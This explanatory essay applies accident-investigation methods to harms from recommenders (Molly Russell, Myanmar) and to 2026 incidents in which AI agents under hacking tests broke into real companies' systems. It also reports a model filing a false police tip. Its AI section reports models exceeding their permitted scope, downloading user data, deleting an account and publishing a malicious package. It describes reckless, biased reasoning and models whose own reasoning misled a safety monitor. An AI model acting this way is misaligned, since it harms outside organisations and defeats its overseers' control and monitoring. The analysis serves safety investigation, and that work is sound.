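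An official inquiry can compel evidence without deciding who should pay damages. The NTSB can subpoena records, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A British coroner obtained evidence from social media companies for the inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. No American agency has a comparable duty to investigate deaths after conversations with chatbots. Congress could create such a duty and leave compensation to the courts. In the Raine case, investigators could first request the complete moderation log and the name of anyone at OpenAI who saw it before 11 April.

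## Harm from recommended content on social media

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 a coroner, the official who investigates such deaths in England, held an inquest into her death. For almost two weeks the court heard about posts on depression, self-harm and suicide she had seen on Instagram and Pinterest, and executives from both companies gave evidence.

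The AI systems in this case were recommenders, programs that choose which posts each person sees. Because other people create the posts, the software's effect is harder to separate from theirs and from the reader's own choices than it would be with a chatbot, which writes its own replies.

### How a recommender ranks posts

A recommender uses information about a user and the available posts to predict how the user will respond to each one. It then weights the predictions and puts the posts in order, as Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom. A simple version is

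score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(comment) + w₃P(share),

where each P is the predicted chance of that response and the company sets the weights w. In an invented example, let the weights be 1, 5 and 10. A cheerful post with chances of 20, 1 and 1 percent scores 0.35. An upsetting post with chances of 5, 6 and 4 percent scores 0.75 and appears first, although far fewer people would like it.

The user's response then feeds into the next prediction. Suppose 5 percent of a girl's feed is about sadness, and she responds to those posts at twice the rate of other posts. If the software fills each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's responses, the odds of a sad post double daily:

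odds after n days = (5/95) × 2ⁿ.

After five days, sad posts would make up 63 percent of her feed. Real recommenders use many more signals and often add variety, so few feeds change this fast. But a mild preference can still lead to a feed dominated by one subject, even if neither the girl nor any engineer intended that.

### What the inquest heard

In the last six months of her life, Molly liked, saved or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts. Of these, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's summary of the evidence, *Molly Russell*. That is roughly one in eight, or 11 to 12 a day.

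These figures show what Molly responded to, not what Instagram recommended. The family's solicitor, Merry Varney, writes in *A family's battle against the tech giants* (2022) that Instagram's owner, Meta, never disclosed everything Molly had viewed. It also held back more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest. In February 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, had ordered Meta to provide information on what its algorithms showed her or how they chose it, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022). Without a full record, nobody outside Meta could calculate how many of the harmful posts she had looked for and how many Instagram had recommended.

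Pinterest's records were more useful. The company disclosed what Molly had seen, including images she had only paused on. It had also sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like", so at least some of this material reached her because software had selected it.

Pinterest's witness, Judson Hoffman, admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it and said he deeply regretted what she had seen. Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, conceded that some of the posts broke Instagram's rules but defended others as safe and often a "cry for help", according to *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity founded in Molly's memory. Lagone's view has merit, since a ban on all posts about despair would also silence people asking for support. However, Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist, told the court that he saw no benefit in the material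 and that it would have made Molly feel more hopeless.

Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he wrote that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This is a weaker claim than the but-for test requires, because Walker did not have to decide whether Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts, which nobody could know.

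He was more cautious about the platforms' algorithms. He found that they sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, including some that Molly had not requested. These periods probably harmed her if they contained this kind of material, but he did not estimate how often they did.

### The inquest on an AcciMap

Walker named both an illness and an outside influence, so he was already looking for several causes. The table places his published findings on the levels of an AcciMap, which is a new arrangement because he did not use that method.

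| Level | What Walker found or recommended | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Algorithms supplied content together with adverts | Whether advertising income affected what children saw |
| Government | It should consider an independent regulator and new laws | Why Britain had no such regulator |
| Company management | Nothing | Who set the goals of the ranking, and what they knew about its effects |
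| Product design | No age checks, no separation of children from adults, no link to a parent's account | Why the companies had chosen this design |
| Family, school and health services | Parents could not see or control the material | Any finding about the school or health care |
| Software and posts | Binge periods; posts that romanticised self-harm or discouraged seeking help | How much of the material the algorithms selected |
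| Molly | A depressive illness that had worsened | |

The management level, where an investigator would expect to find the decisions behind the ranking, is empty. Instagram had introduced ranking by algorithm in 2016. The family's lawyer asked Lagone whether the company had treated children as "guinea pigs", which she denied, but Walker's report does not cover who approved the change or what tests they had seen. By contrast, the NTSB's investigators traced the Tempe crash to particular choices by Uber's managers. Walker had asked Meta for its research, so the gap does not mean he overlooked the question.

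His report does add remedies that would not follow from treating either "depression" or "social media" as the single cause, though some are more convincing than others. Linking a child's account to a parent's might have revealed the Instagram posts, but Molly also used an anonymous Twitter account to ask celebrities for help, and a parent cannot link an account they do not know about. Her deputy headteacher told the court that she had not known the extent of the material Molly could reach. Parents may not have known either, and so would have had little reason to check.

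The companies had 56 days to reply. In its response, *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest promised to work on limiting depressive content for teenagers, for example by no longer offering "more like this" after a teenager opened such a post. Removing that prompt would interrupt the loop in which opening one post leads to more like it, which deleting single posts would not do. Pinterest also promised to bring in an outside firm to test its moderation.

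Meta defended ranking by saying that it is almost universal online and that the volume of posts makes it necessary. In *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), it listed protections including a stricter default setting for new users under 16 and a notification encouraging teenagers to change topic after too long on one. The notification addresses the same loop as Pinterest's measure, but relies on a distressed teenager choosing to change topic. The Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* called the platforms' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising".

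*Automated Trouble* (Saurwein and Spencer-Smith, 2021) offers a way to understand why the companies' replies differed. It draws on media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 about harm on four platforms, and concludes that such harms come from algorithms, product design, commercial interests, users' habits and social context acting together. That conclusion is too broad to guide an investigator by itself, and the sources cannot show how much each factor mattered. The paper's analysis of incentives is more useful. A platform has good reason to fix an algorithm's error, meaning a result that contradicts the platform's own intentions, but less reason to stop amplifying content that keeps people on the site.

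Pinterest's emails were errors by this definition, because Hoffman said they contained material the company would not want anyone to spend much time with. Meta regarded many of the Instagram posts as acceptable, so recommending them was not an error by its own standards. Pinterest is therefore more likely than Meta to correct the problem voluntarily, and Meta's case is a stronger reason for the outside regulator that Walker recommended.

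### Hatred on Facebook in Myanmar

Walker could start from one death and a list of posts, but an investigator of the hatred that spread on Facebook against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, cannot. In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2018 that senior officers should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

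The mission found that extremist Buddhist groups had dehumanised the Rohingya for years and that the authorities had condoned and echoed them. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". In March 2018, according to Time, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of social media's "determining role". The mission was more cautious in its later report, stating that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real violence still had to be examined.

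*Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (The Jakarta Post, 2024) reports that UN investigators studied 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found that the army had secretly run a network of them to spread fear of the Rohingya. In Saurwein and Spencer-Smith's terms, this was manipulation by users, and Facebook's ranking may then have reinforced it.

Methods that start from an event are awkward to apply here. A timeline could begin with the attacks of August 2017, with the arrival of cheap mobile phones, or with the exclusion of the Rohingya, which the mission traces back to the 1960s. Almost no single post passes the but-for test, because the violence would have happened without it. But removing all the posts might have made a difference, just as in the earlier example, where two automated jobs were both about to delete a service and removing both would have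 saved it.

Investigating cases one by one can also miss a large total harm when a platform has a small effect on each of many people. Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar. Suppose, for illustration, that its ranking raised each user's chance of supporting or joining violence by one in 10,000. About 2,000 more people would then support or join violence, but investigators could not identify them, because any one of them might have done so without Facebook.

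A control structure is easier to apply because it describes a continuing process and does not need a first event. The hazard is that Facebook spreads incitement against people at risk of attack. The safety constraint is that the company must limit this spread and know how much incitement is circulating. The reconstruction below is new and draws mainly on the UN mission's report and the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy.

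| Controller | What it controls | Feedback | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking software | Which posts people see first | Users' responses | A response does not reveal whether a post endangers someone else |
| Moderators | Removal of posts and accounts | Users' reports, automatic detection | They found and removed too little; local groups wanted more reviewers who knew Myanmar |
| Facebook's executives | Staffing, rules and ranking goals | Warnings from local groups since 2012; no figures on how hate speech spread in the country | They acted late |
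| Government and army | Laws, police and soldiers | Their own monitoring of Facebook | The government condoned the hatred, and the army organised some of it |

The most useful finding may be that country figures were missing, because without them executives could not tell whether their measures were working. Facebook did report an improvement in Myanmar, where the share of removed hate speech that it had found itself rose from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018. But this share leaves out the hate speech Facebook failed to remove. If 10,000 hateful posts were online and Facebook removed 100, having found 52 of them itself, it could report 52 percent with 9,900 posts still online. A better measure is the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules, which Howard and colleagues list among the ways to evaluate a recommender.

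Local groups had raised concerns with Facebook since 2012, and one person told BSR that the company seemed to have "outsourced the job to us". These groups could report posts but could not remove them or hire anyone. By the autumn of 2018, a year after the attacks, Facebook had more than 60 staff focused on Myanmar, or about one for every 330,000 users, and planned to have 100 by the end of the year. It had no office or staff in the country, although BSR noted that basing employees there might have exposed them to government pressure.

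CAST fits the last row of the table poorly. Leveson tells analysts to assume that people meant well, which is reasonable for an overworked moderator but not for officers running a covert hate campaign. The army was formally responsible for protecting people in Myanmar, but it was attacking them. An analyst who treats this as a feedback problem will miss the main cause. One of BSR's interviewees made a related point: "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem".

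### Linked or contributing

BSR concluded that Facebook was only "linked" to the security risks by users who broke its rules, and did not "cause or contribute to" them through its own actions. Under the UN principles that BSR applied, a company that contributes to a harm must stop doing so, while a linked company has more freedom to decide how to act.

BSR's reasoning holds if the harmful act is posting and Facebook's only failure is not removing the post in time. But BSR also describes how Facebook ranks posts separately for each user, and ranking is Facebook's own action. If ranking gave hateful posts a larger audience, Facebook contributed to the harm. BSR did not establish whether this happened. It recommended research on how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, so it also lacked the evidence to rule out a contribution.

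Facebook's statement was more apologetic and less specific. Alex Warofka, a policy manager, wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, according to *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018). News outlets took this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the BSR report "anodyne" and noted that its findings gave a different account.

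Analysing the control structure suggests remedies that blaming hateful users alone would not. Facebook's executives could have required figures on hate speech for each high-risk country and hired enough people who spoke the local languages before the number of users grew. They could also have made a named manager responsible for answering warnings and let that manager slow the spread of posts during violence. Facebook showed that it could act against powerful users in August 2018, when it banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief.

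These measures probably would not have stopped the attacks. Soldiers carried them out under orders, and the UN mission found that the army had also organised the civilians who joined in. Faster moderation would still have been worthwhile because it might have reduced harassment, protected some activists and made it harder for the army to win public support.

The problem has also continued after attention to it faded. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok during a year of monitoring. This count shows that people still post such material, but it does not measure how many others saw it because of the platforms' ranking.

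### How much the ranking causes

In both cases, it is unclear how much of what people saw was due to their own interests and how much to the recommender. A depressed teenager may look for sad posts, and a person who already hates a minority may look for hateful ones. Recommenders then show them more of the same. Records of what people saw are not enough to separate the two influences, because the user and the software respond to each other.

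Some researchers argue that "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme, mainly affect people who were already inclined to seek such material. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith also cite studies in which "filter bubbles" of like-minded content had only a limited effect. Even if both findings are right, recommendations can still harm vulnerable people such as Molly, who was already ill.

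Howard and colleagues prefer to ask whether a particular design choice in a recommender increases users' exposure to harmful content. They consider it unhelpful to ask whether recommenders in general cause harm, since no two are alike. Surveys and counts of harmful posts can describe users' exposure, but only an experiment can show directly how a design change affects it. The platform usually gives the new design to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else.

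Two experiments on political content show why it matters what a ranked feed is compared with. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, so a feed without ranking is not necessarily safer.

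*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a narrower change. For ten days, the researchers moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 users of X. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. This supports Howard and colleagues' advice to test specific choices. The effect on each person is small, but a platform can apply the same choice to hundreds of millions of people.

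Neither experiment concerned self-harm or ethnic violence. No ethics committee would let researchers increase the number of despairing posts shown to depressed teenagers, so the evidence on the worst harms will probably remain indirect. Platforms could, however, ethically show some teenagers fewer such posts and measure how they fare.

Courts have had to decide without that evidence. In February 2025 a US federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, also covers how they arrange those posts. In March 2026, in a case about app design, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in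 a young woman's mental health problems. California defines a substantial factor as one that is more than remote or trivial, which is close to Walker's "more than minimal".

Regulators can act before anyone proves what caused a particular injury. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender, broke EU law. Britain has made Ofcom the independent regulator that Walker wanted, and since July 2025 platforms there have had to keep content that encourages self-harm out of children's feeds. Ofcom could also ask the largest platforms to run experiments on the feeds of vulnerable teenagers, since Howard and colleagues concluded that those companies have the means.

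## AI agents that acted on real systems during tests, 2026

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude models. In these tests a model works as an agent, taking hundreds of actions without human help. It has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

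In September, Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it regarded the outside systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's private information | As part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |
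| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's system, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | As real, but included in the exercise | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | As simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered a third party's system | As simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

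Anthropic started looking for such cases because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how those agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

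### A setup error or a misaligned model

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it mainly blamed the test setup. It described the incidents it then knew about as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when a model behaves in ways its developers did not want. On this account, the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

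In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

Other sources still give the simpler account. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September findings but still concludes that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

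The setup error easily passes the but-for test, since a sealed environment would have kept the models away from outside systems. The evidence about the models comes from replays in which Anthropic returned to the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and let different models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. A better-behaved model would therefore probably have avoided that step, though one step is weak evidence about a run of many hours. The evidence is more mixed for the internal research model's incident, where Opus 5 almost never held back.

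Both explanations identify a necessary cause, but they lead to different repairs. Anthropic set out these repairs on 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and in September.

| | Setup error | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Seal the environment, check it before every test and monitor the run live | Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and add tasks that reward stopping at a genuine obstacle |
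| Who would act | Evaluation staff and contractors | Training staff |
| Evidence that it works | Sealing would have prevented all four incidents | Newer models did serious harm in about a third of simulated tests, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5 |
| What it leaves unsolved | Misbehaviour in tests that need internet access | The remaining third |

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing off connections left open by mistake would not have prevented the incident.

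The misbehaviour was also hard to find by ordinary sampling. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected outside organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one such run among 500 chosen at random is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

Yet when Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs. This figure is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke misconduct. Even so, the contrast suggests that test conditions greatly affect the results, and that testers have to create the right conditions to find the fault before release. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

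### System, context and cognition

The framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed in 2025 can include both single-cause explanations. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three categories:

- System factors, the category in which they put OpenAI's sycophantic update, are developers' choices that shape the agent wherever people use it.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation. They cover the task, the tools available and the information the agent receives.
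- Cognitive errors are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a flaw in an agent's output or behaviour, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind.

They also specify the records an investigator needs. Documentation and records of changes to the model help identify system factors. User prompts, material from outside sources and details of the tools help identify contextual factors. To identify cognitive errors, investigators need the agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Some records, such as the reasoning trace, can be relevant to all three categories.

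Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the Claude incidents using this framework, so the one below is a new reconstruction from Anthropic's reports.

| Category | Factor | Main record needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anthropic left some tasks that reward stopping out of Mythos 5's training | Training records |
| System | The command for giving up did not work for the Opus 4.6 version | Harness code and logs |
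| Contextual: task | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag | Prompts |
| Contextual: tools | The environment had an open internet connection | Network settings |
| Contextual: information | A real company had almost the same name as Opus 4.7's fictional target | Test design and web results |
| Cognitive: understanding | Mythos 5 interpreted signs of the real internet as parts of a simulation | Reasoning trace and replays |
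| Cognitive: deciding | Opus 4.7 hardly considered whether it had permission | Reasoning trace and replays |
| Cognitive: acting | The Opus 4.6 version accidentally cut off its own target | Action log |

The failed exit command is a useful addition because the explanations "open connection" and "misaligned model" both leave it out. The Opus 4.6 version tried eight times to abandon the task after losing its target. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a way to give up without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit would therefore probably have prevented both incidents with very little effort. In its August practices for outside testers, Anthropic asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, but does not mention giving the model a way to quit.

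The framework is less helpful for deciding how much to trust a reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues warn that traces do not always match the reasoning that produces a model's actions. They had this difficulty with their own example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. They could not determine from public documents whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands or had recognised and followed them.

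Anthropic had the traces in July but still reached a conclusion it later withdrew. It made progress by changing the evidence in a transcript and running the model again. This requires access to the model as well as its logs, and Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers arrange such access for investigators of serious incidents. Investigators also need developers to keep transcripts long enough. Anthropic found the January incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. If it had kept them for only 30 days, its default for users' conversations according to Ezell and colleagues, the record of the incident would have been deleted months earlier.

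### The people around the model

Ezell and colleagues borrow from HFACS, which includes supervision and organisational influences, but their three categories cover only the agent, its design and its surroundings. A STAMP control structure can also include a contractor who misunderstands a client or a manager who chooses between two versions of a model. No CAST analysis of these incidents appears to have been published, so this one is also a new reconstruction.

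The hazard is a model attacking systems whose owners have not agreed to a test. The safety constraint requires testers to keep the model to agreed targets, stop it quickly if it goes beyond them, and tell anyone affected.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it received | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its actions during the test | The prompt and the result of each action | It attacked systems outside the exercise |
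| Irregular, the contractor | The test environment | Network and test logs, without thorough review | It did not know about the open connection |
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | Prompts and permission to start a test | The contractor's understanding of the setup | They did not verify the isolation or set limits on targets |
| Anthropic's monitoring staff | Review and interruption of runs | Usually a sample of transcripts, after the run | They did not stop the attacks |
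| Anthropic's training staff | Training tasks and the choice of final model | Alignment tests and employees' opinions | They chose a version without some of the tasks that reward stopping |

In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The misunderstanding is more informative because an engineer can correct a setting, but if two organisations each rely on the other to seal an environment, the next one may also be open. Anthropic now wants the isolation verified before every test. Naming the person at each company who has to sign that check would help.

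According to Anthropic, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work since April, but this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. This was reasonable only if the test environment was sealed, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on that single layer of protection.

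One of Anthropic's other monitors would probably have missed the worst incident even if it had been running. In a test, this monitor, which checks completed runs for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50 percent when researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed it only the user's messages, the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and this text misled the monitor too. The monitor was therefore not independent of the model, just as the pharmacy's filter was not independent of its chatbot.

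Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution. The same software would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because that model wrote that it had reached a real company. A monitoring team could run the software twice, with and without the reasoning, and examine any run that either version flags. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch these behaviours in its own tests.

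Examining the training decision explains more than the phrase "misaligned model" does. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a real obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not practise on these tasks, and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

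Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake, though it had some reason to do so at the time. It had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. In a later experiment, wider training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the bias. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, people's preference for a more agreeable product outweighed a weak warning. A release manager could require a larger test whenever a more popular version scores worse on safety. That would have been more useful here than an instruction to care more about alignment.

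Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could do nothing to protect themselves until Anthropic noticed.

### A false tip to the police

Detection was also slow in a case that did not involve a hacking test. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

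*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Noticing the tip sooner would not have prevented it, but if the website had passed it on, detectives could have spent those 81 days following a false lead without knowing where it came from.

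Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account of such behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the model's tool for fetching webpages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents.

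According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and the company is changing Claude's training in response. That explanation does not obviously fit the police tip. A model told to perform tasks on random webpages will sometimes find a form, and filling out a form is an ordinary task. Whatever the model's character, the people who designed the assignment could have prevented this tip either by using copies of webpages or by excluding forms addressed to the police and other emergency services.

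### Can a model have a mistaken picture?

The prompt that wrongly told Claude it had no internet access looks much like the outdated airport chart that misled the Comair pilots. In STAMP's terms, each gave a controller an inaccurate process model.

A program's process model can be as simple as a stored number, but it is less clear whether a language model has any stable picture that guides its actions. An investigator can test this by changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether its actions change. Anthropic ran several such experiments.

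| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record suggesting that the company was real | It continued to engage with the company in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23%, mostly by reading |
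| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It mentioned this possibility in 88%, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that a system was on the public internet | It abandoned its original plan, but in 22% looked for a simulated alternative |

A mistaken understanding of the situation explains the internal research model's actions fairly well. It also explains Opus 4.7's actions if the analyst finds the right mistake. Opus 4.7 had already correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about having permission, so clearer evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

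Mythos 5 fits less well, because signs that the systems were real changed what it wrote but not what it did. Only an unmistakable statement stopped it. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence that way in only 1 percent of its actions. The information was available and the model could interpret it correctly, so an analyst whose only explanation is "it thought it was in a simulation" repeats Anthropic's July mistake.

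Treating the model as a controller is still useful because it directs attention to feedback. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the exercise. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent when three of its own turns had followed. Testers could repeat the reminder throughout a run, though that would not replace a monitor that can block actions. Anthropic also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a setup failure makes the claim about access false.

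Comparing a model with a pilot is riskier when it comes to intentions. Leveson starts by assuming good intentions, which is sensible for the Comair crew, who had every reason to want a safe flight. But an investigation of misalignment has to establish, among other things, whether a model gives enough weight to other people's safety, and assuming from the start that it does favours the setup-error explanation.

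A model's account of its actions is also unusually easy to influence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when it was told its answers were private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity showed only weak signs of unexpressed doubts. An analyst can still ask, as Leveson does, why an action made sense, but should treat the answer as a hypothesis and test it by replaying the run with different evidence.

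## How far a reconstruction can be trusted

Two people who apply the same method to the same accident often explain it differently. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a test in which thirty people who worked in safety or related fields learned AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that ties each failure to a task in the system. They analysed the Tempe crash with all three methods and did so again four weeks later.

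The task in the study was much easier than a real investigation. Participants received the contributing factors in advance, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST, along with a finished control structure. AcciMap users only had to place each factor at a level and draw the links between factors. CAST users matched each factor to a control or feedback channel and then classified the failure. The table gives the share of one analysis that reappeared in another.

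| Task | Same person, four weeks later | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors at levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: drawing links | 36% | 27% |
| CAST: matching factors to channels | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classifying failures | 43% | 56% |

None of the tasks reached the researchers' target of at least 80 percent. The middle column gives averages for all 30 people, while the last column gives medians for ten of the more experienced ones. This difference between the columns may explain why people seem to agree more with each other than with themselves about CAST's failure types.

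The links are the weakest part, and a careless measure would hide this. Between 37 factors there are 37 × 36 = 1,332 possible arrows. Suppose two analysts each draw 40 arrows and have 11 in common. They agree about 96 percent of all possible arrows, but only because neither drew most of them. The researchers therefore used a correlation that corrects for this:

(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)),

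where H is the number of arrows both analysts drew, C the number neither drew, and F and M the numbers that only the first or only the second drew. In this example it comes to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the study, the typical correlation between two people's complete analyses was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap.

An AcciMap's arrows, which represent its claims about what caused what, should therefore be trusted less than its boxes. Only four of the 30 people reproduced more than about 60 percent of their own arrows. The boxes may be less reliable than the table suggests, because the participants did not have to find the factors themselves. CAST's lead is also uncertain, because its users had fewer factors to sort and did not have to draw the control structure.

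However, most participants were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis. Only two rated their knowledge of STAMP and CAST as medium or high. Professionals with months for the work might agree more.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises one by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), in which three teams drew AcciMaps in a healthcare setting. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links, and agreed more about the people and processes closest to the events than about the organisation. This is a problem for anyone who uses these methods to look beyond the operator, because analysts agree least about the levels the methods add. Branford, in *An investigation into the validity and reliability of the AcciMap approach*, had several people analyse one accident using the same guidelines. Each result differed from the experts' and from everyone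 else's. Some differences were trivial and better instructions could have removed others, but some came from judgements that no instructions could settle.

Combining several analyses can make a reconstruction more reliable, depending on how they are combined. Suppose an accident has 20 real factors and 60 plausible but irrelevant ones, and each analyst lists 10 of the real factors and 6 of the irrelevant ones. Merging three analysts' lists gives about 17 real factors and 16 irrelevant ones. Keeping only the factors that at least two analysts listed gives 10 real ones and fewer than 2 irrelevant ones.

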